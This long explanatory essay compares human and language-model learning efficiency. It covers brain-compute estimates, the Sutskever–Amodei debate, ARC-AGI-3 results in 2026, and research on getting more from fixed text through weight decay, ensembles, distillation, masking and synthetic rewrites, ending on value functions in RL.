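People may need less data than language models because their brains do more computing on each piece of it. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Joe Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating it in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and the methods based on neurons and their connections mostly gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities with the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

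Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP by adulthood. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The costs in the table assume a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour.

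| Assumed rate of the brain (FLOP per second) | Total by age 18 (FLOP) | Llama 3.1's training divided by this total | Cost of renting chips for the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 6,700 | $8,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 67 | $800,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 | $80 million |

By the middle estimate, Llama 3.1 used about 117,000 times as many words as a child hears but only 67 times as much compute as a brain uses by adulthood. If a child hears 100 million words by age 13, the brain performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word over that time. Llama 3.1's training took about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per word, roughly a thousandth as much. Much of the brain's work goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, so the comparison overstates how much computation the brain devotes to each word. It is still consistent with Smith's suspicion that data-efficient models may be no cheaper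 to run.

For a small lab, the costs in the last column matter more than the comparison with Llama. If the middle estimate is right, a lab that knew the brain's method could afford a thousand childhood-sized training runs with $1 billion. At the high estimate it could afford about twelve, and a company with more chips would have a large advantage in developing the same idea. These costs exclude finding the method, and today's chips might run it much less efficiently than they run transformers.

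### Sutskever's argument from mathematics and coding

Evolution could explain why people learn from so little data. A newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a model starts with random parameters. If people need so little data only because they are born knowing a lot, a better learning method might not exist, or might be of little use without that inborn knowledge.

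Sutskever accepts that evolution explains some human skills. LeCun has pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in about 10 hours, but Sutskever replied that they already see extremely well. He told Patel that at five, though he had spent most of his time at home, he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. Evolution may have supplied much of that ability, as well as much of human dexterity, which robots can match only after a huge amount of simulated practice.

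He says this explanation seems to fail for mathematics and coding. People learn both quickly and use them reliably, even though both are too recent for evolution to have built in knowledge of them. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning, which researchers could in principle build into a machine.

The amounts of data support his claim about speed. A pupil who has 150 hours of mathematics lessons a year for 12 years gets 1,800 hours. If the teachers talked at 150 words a minute without pausing, the pupil would hear about 16 million words. For a mathematics model published in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 120 billion tokens, or about 90 billion words, from mathematical web pages. That is over 5,000 times as much, and it doesn't include the text from which a model learns other subjects, such as law or medicine. However, the model could solve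 competition problems that most pupils can't, so even in mathematics the two did not reach the same level.

The inference from "recent" to "not inherited" is less secure, because people may learn arithmetic and reading with abilities that evolved for something else. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this neuronal recycling. He argues that arithmetic reuses an inborn sense of quantity and that reading reuses visual areas that recognise objects. Coding draws on the older abilities of planning, language and keeping track of where things are. People also designed mathematical notation, programming languages and school courses for other people to learn, and notation that nobody could learn would not have survived. These subjects may therefore suit the human brain even though it did not evolve for them.

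This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Learning calculus takes much more than an inborn sense of quantity, and whatever else it takes must be fairly general. However, Sutskever's own discussion of emotion gives the objection some support. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever thinks emotions may work like a value function that evolution built in. If he is right, people do inherit part of what makes them effective learners, but that part is simple, widely useful and not specific to any subject.

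Sutskever's caveat about neurons matters most for cost, because if each neuron does much more computing than researchers assume, humans could have a better learning method that is still too expensive to copy. David Beniaguev and colleagues provided some evidence for the caveat in 2021, when they found that they needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron in detail. But imitating a neuron can take much more computing than the neuron contributes to thought, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computing than adding two numbers.

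### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei explained the gap differently in a 2026 interview with Patel. He thinks pre-training lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A model starts from random parameters, so pre-training has to supply what evolution gave people as well as what they learn in childhood. On this view, comparing a model's 27 trillion words with a person's 100 million leaves out what evolution gave the person.

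Sutskever had already accepted part of this. In the earlier interview he told Patel that pre-training is an attempt to fill the role of both evolution and childhood, although he sees big differences between it and both of them. The two men mainly disagree about how much of the gap in learning efficiency the comparison with evolution explains.

In a 2020 forecast of when powerful AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, more than 10¹⁵ times the computation used to train Llama 3.1. If a lab had to repeat evolution's search to find the brain's learning method, neither a new lab nor an incumbent could afford the computation.

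But evolution can't have passed on much information. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, so it holds less than a gigabyte, and it also has to describe the rest of the body. The largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, around a thousand times as much as the genome. So evolution can't have given people anything like the detailed knowledge a model gets from pre-training. It could have given them a good initial structure, some useful instincts and a good way of learning, which is roughly what a research-focused lab hopes to discover. Amodei's account may explain the gap, but it doesn't show that researchers can't close it.

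If pre-training plays the role of evolution, as his account suggests, a better test is how quickly a model learns something new after pre-training, compared with a person. Models can learn from material in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

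A person who learned a new language that quickly would seem a very efficient learner. But Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that the model benefited mostly from the translated examples in the grammar book, and little from the explanations of the rules, which a human student might find most helpful.

### Reliability and learning on the job

Much of what people admire in human learning is separate from sample efficiency, including robustness and continual learning. A robust skill still works when circumstances change. Continual learning, or learning on the job, requires a model to keep what it learns after release. A method could improve any one of the three without improving the others. A model might pick up a new programming language from ten examples, then fail when a customer words the request differently, or lose everything it learned when the conversation ends.

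Patel distinguished how much data a model needs from how hard it is to teach the model what one wants. A senior researcher can teach a new colleague a way of thinking by showing them some code and explaining a few decisions. To teach a model the same thing with RL, a developer has to build a task and a reliable way of scoring it. Better sample efficiency would reduce the number of attempts the model needs at each task, and so the computing required. It would not necessarily reduce the labour, because someone would still have to build the tasks.

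Sutskever thinks learning on the job is very important. He thinks pre-training led people to imagine AGI as a finished system that can already do everything, whereas humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning it later. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that is eager to learn and becomes a programmer or a doctor through experience. Patel added that copies of one model could work in many jobs at once and combine what they learned, which people can't do.

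Even a company whose models learn slowly could gain that advantage. If its method needs a hundred times as many examples as a person does, but it has thousands of copies of a model at work, the company may still accumulate skill faster than any individual. It would need permission to learn from customers' work and a way to combine what the copies learn without damaging old skills. The incumbents have far more users than any research-focused lab, so continual learning without better sample efficiency would probably favour them.

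### ARC-AGI-3

It is easier to test how fast a model learns in an unfamiliar setting than how efficiently it learned language, because people and models can start on the same day with the same instructions. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests both this way with a set of 135 games. The foundation had said in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it hoped the scoring would allow a formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded the foundation, has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently someone acquires new skills.

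#### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes each game as a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player must discover them by acting and watching what happens. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals.

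The designers tried to prevent players from winning by luck or memory. Random play should complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the introductory first level. They checked that two games were distinct by asking whether one short program could solve both. They published 25 games as demonstrations and kept 110 private, making the private ones harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models.

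For the human comparison, the foundation recorded 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. It says that people can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but an average person might not solve them all.

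A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

score = (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. The baseline is the median person, by number of actions, among those who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the less efficient of the middle two. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the foundation generally stops the attempt to save money. A model that beats the baseline gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

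The score counts only actions in the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points, and the score doesn't include how much data or compute its developer used to train it.

#### Scores in 2026

When the foundation launched the benchmark in March, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, measured against the second-best of ten human players. In the paper's April revision, the top score is 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, measured against the easier baseline described above.

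The scores then rose very fast. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 20 times as high as GPT-5.5, released three months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a further fourfold rise with Claude Opus 5 in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows the score doubling in September.

| Model | Score on ARC Prize's standard set-up |
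|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Part of the remaining difficulty was memory. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model carries from one step to the next. With the official harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. In July OpenAI used two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise older material when space ran short. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

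The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% overall with these settings. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be almost fivefold, but OpenAI's title describes a tripling, so the two percentages may come from different sets of games. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not software built specially for the benchmark.

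In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that keeps the model's reasoning. The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, mattered much less when the harness kept that reasoning. Reducing effort from maximum to medium lowered the score from 62.7% to 38.6% on the standard harness, but only from 98.6% to 98.4% on the other. So by September Astra could work out unfamiliar rules from very few moves, and most of the points it lost on the standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

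#### What the scores say about learning

These results are strong evidence that language models can learn efficiently outside their training data. The foundation's paper still described machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation", at least of the kind that produces major innovations, as far out of reach. Five months later, ARC Prize reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in compact logical form and invented its own shorthand for planning. Amodei's account would predict this, because it holds that a model that took trillions of words to train can still learn new rules quickly afterwards.

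It is less clear how new the games were to the later models. Developers had known the format since at least March, so they could have generated thousands of similar games, kept the successful attempts and trained on those. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this method and suggests that it raised scores on the two earlier versions of the benchmark. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model correctly used the benchmark's code for colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would resemble Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice.

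Witness, a smaller private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, gives some support to this suspicion. It had not attracted the same attention from developers, and The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved far less on it than on ARC-AGI-3 and only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar puzzles, but his test can't show what Anthropic actually trained on, and it covers Opus 5 rather than Astra. Special training is also unlikely to explain the whole rise, because ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from its public ones by design.

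People still learned the games much more cheaply. At 55 games per test, Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 a game. If the price of a given ability falls fivefold a year, as it did on FrontierMath, this difference could disappear in less than two years.

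The games also test only some of what Sutskever and Patel have in mind. Each game lasts minutes, gives a clear signal when a player completes a level, and requires no memory of earlier weeks. A new employee may need six months to become useful, often with vague goals and little feedback. Astra's score is little evidence of whether a model could learn such a job, and a lab that solved this problem would have a capability that near-perfect play on ARC-AGI-3 does not demonstrate.

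## Getting more from a fixed amount of text

The human example gives some reason to think much better learning is possible, but a lab needs a method that runs on chips. Several research groups have tested how far known techniques go by fixing the amount of text, treating compute as nearly unlimited, and looking for the lowest loss they can reach on text of the same kind that the model hasn't seen. This imitates a future with plenty of chips and little new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows about fourfold.

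Most of these experiments use 100 to 200 million tokens, or 75 to 150 million words. That is close to BabyLM's upper figure for the number of words a child encounters, so the results are fairly easy to compare with human learning. But it is also about a hundred-thousandth of a frontier training set, and a gain at this size may not hold at that scale.

### Rereading the same text

The obvious use for spare compute is to train on the same text several times. Each complete pass is called an epoch. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four epochs worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh text, and that the benefit of further passes then shrank quickly (summarised in Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, 2026). Muennighoff's team fitted a formula in which repeated text counts for less and less, and an extra pass can be useless but never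 harmful.

Kim's team found that repeating data can be harmful. When they trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, the loss on new text fell for several epochs and then rose. Muennighoff's team had noticed this too, and left most such runs out of its fit. The cause is overfitting. A model that sees a passage many times can lower its training loss by memorising the passage, including its names, dates and typing errors, and this makes it worse at predicting new text.

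Larger models have more room to memorise, so they overfit sooner. Justin Lovelace and colleagues built this into a new formula in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026):

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of epochs, so UR is the total number of tokens the model processes. The last term, the penalty for overfitting, is zero for a single epoch and grows with more epochs, a larger model or less text.

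Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that this formula predicts a worse model when training compute exceeds a certain level. For 100 million tokens, that level is about 10¹⁸ FLOP. They trace the problem partly to weight decay, a training setting that Lovelace's team had held constant.

### Stronger weight decay

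Kim's team trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, the best loss was 3.75, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters.

They then tuned weight decay for each model. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. If a parameter helps to predict many different passages, later updates keep pushing it away from zero. A parameter that only helps the model recall one passage gets fewer of these updates, so it shrinks. The usual strength is 0.1, a value many developers copied from GPT-3. The best strength was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. At the learning rate the team used for the largest model, a strength of 3.2 halves a parameter in about 220 steps if nothing pushes it back, compared with about 6,900 steps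 at a strength of 0.1.

The usual value had caused little trouble because developers normally train for about one epoch, and a model gains little from memorising a passage it will not see again. So the finding doesn't mean that existing frontier models use the wrong setting.

With the stronger settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss. The losses fitted the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. On this curve, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of about 3.43 on this text.

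### Averaging several models

Kim's team lowered the loss further with an ensemble, a group of models that make each prediction together. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and the text in a different order, and averaged their outputs. To see why averaging can help, suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.5. Their losses are 2.30 and 0.69, or 1.50 on average, but the average of their probabilities, 0.3, has a loss of only 1.20. Kim's team averaged the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, but the principle is similar. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes, and separately trained models seem to learn somewhat different features of the text.

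An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As the number of models grows without limit, the estimated loss falls to 3.34, or to 3.27 if each model trains for more epochs with less weight decay. Each model then overfits more, but averaging cancels much of the resulting error. For infinitely many models that are also infinitely large, the estimate is 3.17.

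An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of them. The team avoided this extra compute by distilling an ensemble of eight into a single model. They had the ensemble generate text without any prompt, mixed this with the real text, and trained a new model on the mixture. The ensemble had 2.4 billion parameters in total and a loss of 3.32. The new model had 300 million parameters and a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model.

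More surprisingly, a 300-million-parameter model trained partly on the output of a single model of the same size also beat its teacher, reaching a loss of about 3.43. One theory is that the new model starts from different random parameters and learns different features, so it combines what two models would have learned.

### What "5.17 times less data" means

Kim's team converted these losses into amounts of text. They ran the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and drew a curve through the four best losses. The values they report are consistent with roughly this curve, where D is in billions of tokens:

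L(D) = 1.94 + 1.24/D^0.235

The curve gives a loss of 3.75 at 0.2 billion tokens. It reaches 3.17 at about 1.03 billion tokens, which is 5.17 times as much text. Most rows of the table below come from the team's own figures, but the saving for the distilled model and the loss for the five-model ensemble are calculated from the curve.

| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the standard recipe would need | Saving |
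|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 200 million tokens | 1 |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 458 million | 2.29 |
| Distilled model with 300 million parameters | 3.36 | about 560 million | about 2.8 |
| Ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters | about 3.27 | 750 million | 3.75 |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 1,034 million | 5.17 |

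The headline 5.17-fold saving describes an ensemble nobody can train, because it is extrapolated first to infinitely many models and then to models of infinite size. The best ensemble the team trained achieved a 3.75-fold saving. Measured against a single infinitely large model with strong weight decay, the infinite ensemble saves only about 2.3-fold (5.17/2.29). Half of the 5.17-fold improvement, on a logarithmic scale, comes from correcting a weight decay setting that was wrong for repeated text.

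### A larger saving in mathematics

The same paper reports a 17.5-fold saving in training data in a narrower setting. The team took a finished model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with an earlier study's settings.

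Some of this gain has little to do with scarce text. One model trained on the 4 billion tokens scored 30.6% with the earlier study's settings and 34.5% with a smaller batch size (the amount of text per update). Repeating the text raised the score to 35.8%, and the ensemble added the rest. The team did not tune the 73-billion-token run in the same way, and a better batch size might have helped it too. The base model had also already been trained on an enormous amount of text. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to teach an existing model a new subject from limited documents.

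### The slowrun contest

Akshay Vegesna and colleagues at Q Labs turned the problem into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, in February 2026. Entrants all train on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. The unlimited track allows up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week. A single model with strong weight decay set the first record with a loss of 3.402, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 3.264 the next day. In March a contributor trained each new model partly on the predictions of the one before it, which lowered the loss to 3.126. By 23 April the record was 3.001.

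In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.987 and equated this to a 12.9-fold saving of text. The method reduces the computation an ensemble needs by saving many versions of a model during one training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, starts high, falls until the model settles, and then jumps up again so that the model moves to a different solution. Each version learns from the previous one as well as from the text. A small set of held-back text determines how much weight each version gets in the average. The method needed only about 56 epochs to match an ordinary ensemble trained for 256. But going from 256 epochs to 960 raised the saving only from about 12-fold to 12.9-fold.

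This figure isn't comparable with the 5.17 from Kim's team because it uses a different baseline, an ordinary model trained with a small open program called nanochat. The 12.9-fold saving already includes the gains from strong weight decay, ensembling and distillation, so multiplying it by 5.17 would count those gains twice.

The contest results show roughly how much compute it takes to train on less text. Q Labs estimates that one hour on eight H100 chips is about 100 times the compute of a single-epoch nanochat run. The April record took 68 hours on 32 chips, or roughly 27,000 times the compute of that run, and reached a loss that would otherwise require about 12 times as much text. If that text had been available, training a model 12 times as large on it would have taken about 144 times the compute of the nanochat run. The record therefore used nearly 200 times as much compute as training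 on more text would have.

### Masking and diffusion models

Another line of work hides part of the text from the model. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly masked tokens anywhere in a passage, not only the next one. The masked tokens change each epoch, so the model gets a different exercise each time it sees a passage. In 2025 two groups, led by Jinjie Ni and Mihir Prabhudesai, reported that diffusion models beat ordinary language models when text is scarce.

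Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a lower loss than the ordinary model, 3.60 against 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered the diffusion model's loss to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. The ordinary model isn't necessarily better, because the diffusion model's figure is only an upper bound on its loss. But the diffusion model's large advantage had disappeared, and the two kinds of model were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of the reported advantage probably came from comparing diffusion models with badly tuned ordinary models.

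Masking itself still helped a little. Xu's team trained ordinary models to predict the next token both from clean text and from a copy with some tokens masked. These models did better than models trained with strong weight decay alone at every size the team tried, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They estimated that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text, but the method processes every passage twice.

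The 2024 BabyLM competition gave a similar result. The winning entry, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next token and to fill in masked words. The organisers also found that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher, even though the rules fixed the amount of text.

### Text written by models

Compute can also turn existing text into more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Adding the rewrites to the original 200 million tokens had the same effect as training on 1.48 times as much original text, and the benefit seemed to level off at 32 versions. They did better with "megadocs", which combine everything generated from a document into a single long text. Placing all the rewrites before the original raised the multiplier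 to 1.64. Cutting the original into pieces and inserting written reasoning that leads from each piece to the next raised it to 1.80.

The rewriting model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had been trained on trillions of tokens. Some of the information in those tokens may have passed to the new model, which would then have learned indirectly from far more than 200 million tokens. Kim's team argues that this does not explain the whole gain, but couldn't afford to train a capable rewriter from scratch.

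*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. In one experiment, an outside model trained on 11 trillion tokens rewrote 32% of the training text. The new model's average loss fell, but very unevenly. On computer code, which the outside model had trained on heavily, loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694 bits per byte. On one collection of ordinary web text, it was 0.827 without rewrites and 0.828 with them. One would expect this if much of the benefit came from knowledge the outside model already had.

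Roberts's team avoided this problem in their other experiment by training a rewriter on 5 billion tokens and nothing else. They then used its rewrites to train a new model of the same size. The new model beat the best model trained only on the original text at every size up to 3 billion parameters. With the original text alone, the 3-billion-parameter model got worse after three epochs. So rewriting can get more from a fixed text without outside help. Rewriting takes about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token, on top of the 6 FLOP for training on it, and the team included this compute when comparing the models.

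Some researchers hoped that a model could learn useful habits from artificial data that contained no language, in a stage called pre-pretraining. One kind of data consists of strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ([()][]), which might prepare a model for nested clauses. Another comes from grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. Work by Stern and colleagues casts doubt on the approach. They first reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from pre-pretraining. When they changed the random starting values of some parameters, the models with and without pre-pretraining both improved, but the one without it improved more, and the difference between them disappeared.

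With a fixed compute budget, repeating 100 million tokens of real text always gave a lower loss than spending part of the budget on artificial data. With extra compute for the artificial data, two of the methods helped on 50 million and 100 million tokens of real text, but not on 1 billion. The models also forgot much of what they had learned from the artificial data once they started training on language. These results are discouraging for labs that want to give a model human-like starting knowledge through a separate first stage of training, but they are little evidence about building such knowledge into the network's design.

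### How the gains compare with the human ratio

Qwen3's ratios of about 12,000 to a well-read adult and 270,000 to a child are 4.1 and 5.4 orders of magnitude. The table gives the measured savings in the same unit.

| Work | Distinct text | Compared with | Saving | Tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, masking | 200–400 million tokens | Strong weight decay alone | 1.3 | 0.1 |
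| Kim and colleagues, megadocs, 2026 | 200 million, plus an outside rewriter | One model with strong weight decay | 1.80 | 0.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, trained ensemble, 2025 | 200 million | Standard recipe | 3.75 | 0.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, estimated limit, 2025 | 200 million | Standard recipe | 5.17 | 0.7 |
| Mandal and colleagues, slowrun | 100 million | Nanochat model | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, mathematics, 2025 | 4 billion, after ordinary pre-training | Earlier study's settings, 73 billion tokens | 17.5 | 1.2 |

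Measured in tenfold steps, the slowrun's 12.9-fold saving, the best general result, covers about a quarter of the distance to the generous adult figure and a fifth of the distance to the child's. It is a little more than halfway to the 100-fold saving that Core Automation is seeking.

The slowrun models are still weak in absolute terms. The best ensemble in *q0* answered 49% of ARC-Easy questions correctly. These are school science questions, mostly with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

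Some of the gains combine. Kim and colleagues found that rewriting and megadocs still helped when they also used ensembles. Learning from a single model of the same size did not help further, perhaps because it already works like a small ensemble. Masking helps even with strong weight decay, but diffusion training and weight decay have largely the same effect. If the slowrun saving, megadocs and masking multiplied fully, the total would be 12.9 × 1.8 × 1.3, or about 30-fold, which is 1.5 tenfold steps. Nobody has shown that they do, and the megadoc figure includes help from an outside model, so 30-fold is an optimistic estimate of their combined gain at this scale.

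### Whether the savings last at larger scale

Kim and colleagues expect the savings to persist as the amount of text grows, because their fitted curves for the different recipes have nearly the same exponent and floor. If the losses of two recipes follow E + A₁/D^α and E + A₂/D^α, where D is the amount of text, the first recipe needs (A₁/A₂)^(1/α) times as much text as the second to reach any given loss. But they call these fits noisy, and their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, while Llama 3.1's had nearly 10,000 times as many.

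Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that extra passes are worth less as models and texts grow. They trained models of up to 600 million parameters and estimated a ceiling on how much repetition can ever add, counted in extra copies of the original text:

R\* ≈ 56,000 · (D/N)^(−0.42) · N^(−0.41)

D/N is the number of distinct tokens per parameter. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the ceiling is about four extra copies. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 39 tokens per parameter, it is about 0.2, so endless repetition would help no more than adding 20% more text. That model is almost 700 times larger than any the team trained, and the constants have wide error margins. The team also relies on this kind of extrapolation when it recommends fewer than four epochs for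 large models and considers paraphrasing ineffective from 7 billion parameters upwards.

This is consistent with the results from Roberts's team, where rewriting helped a model with 3 billion parameters. That model had fewer than two tokens of original text per parameter, and Qin's team also expects paraphrasing to work better when text is that scarce.

The disagreement with Kim's team is also smaller than it looks, because the two groups assume very different amounts of compute. The largest models in the 2025 experiments had seven parameters per token of text. At that ratio, a model trained on Llama 3.1's text would have about 109 trillion parameters, and the best ensemble used five models. Savings of this size may well be possible with frontier training sets, but they would take far more compute than anyone now uses.

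Baron and colleagues estimate that, with U distinct tokens, an ensemble of two models does better than a single model once the compute budget exceeds about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 FLOP. For 100 million tokens that is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs very little. For Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens it is about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 4,000 times what Meta used to train the model. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, a developer would reach that level about six years after Llama 3.1, or around 2030. But Baron's team fitted this formula on 25 million to 400 million tokens, and extrapolating to trillions means a small error in the exponent would move the date by a year or more.

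Choosing weight decay well matters much earlier. To make this easier, researchers measured the best value in many small runs and fitted a formula that predicts it from model size, amount of text and number of epochs. In their tests, the formula predicted nearly the best setting for a run with 16 times the compute. On 100 million tokens, combining the formula with ensembles lowered the loss to under 3.20, from 3.35, the best the older recipe achieved at any budget.

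### Who can use these methods

Nearly all of these methods use more compute so that they need less text, which favours the companies with the most chips. Those companies can take the methods from published papers, several of which include the code.

Discovering such methods, however, is cheap. At the prices Q Labs gives, the April record cost about $4,200 in chip time, not counting failed attempts. A lab with $1 billion could run a great many experiments of this size. The hard part would be finding out which results still hold with a thousand times as much text.

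The mathematics experiment is the closest test of training on a company's internal records, the case that suits small labs better. Eight models that each read 4 billion tokens twice would process 64 billion tokens, fewer than the 73 billion in the run they were compared with, so the extra training compute need not be large. Access to the records and a good base model would matter more in that case than an incumbent's larger budget, and a small lab can get the base model for free, as Kim's team did with Llama.

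## Proposals for a different way of learning

The methods in the previous section still train a model to predict human text. Other researchers want to change what a model learns from, when it learns, or how it learns. Their proposals range from a better way of scoring attempts in RL, which any developer could add to an existing model, to a brain-like algorithm that would replace language models.

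### Value functions

The value functions that Sutskever favours would ease the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of telling which steps led to the result. A value function estimates the chance of success from the problem and the work so far. It learns to do this from the final scores of earlier attempts.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and eight succeed. One of the failed attempts has 1,000 steps. The first 299 are sound and raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%. At step 300 the model misreads a condition, and the chance drops to 10%. The remaining 700 steps build on the mistake, and the chance falls to zero.

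Simple RL subtracts the group's average score, 0.5, from the final score, 0, and gives every step the resulting signal of −0.5. It therefore discourages the 299 sound steps as strongly as the mistake. A value function that accurately estimated these chances would give −0.5 to step 300, a total of +0.1 to the steps before it, and a total of −0.1 to the steps after it.

Simple RL still works eventually, because sound steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but it can take very many attempts. If a good early step raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, a developer would need about 5,000 attempts with the step and 5,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. An accurate value function would show the same difference in a single attempt.

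Sutskever gave Patel a similar example, in which a model gives up on a line of reasoning after a thousand steps and can learn at once not to start on it again.

#### DeepSeek's objections

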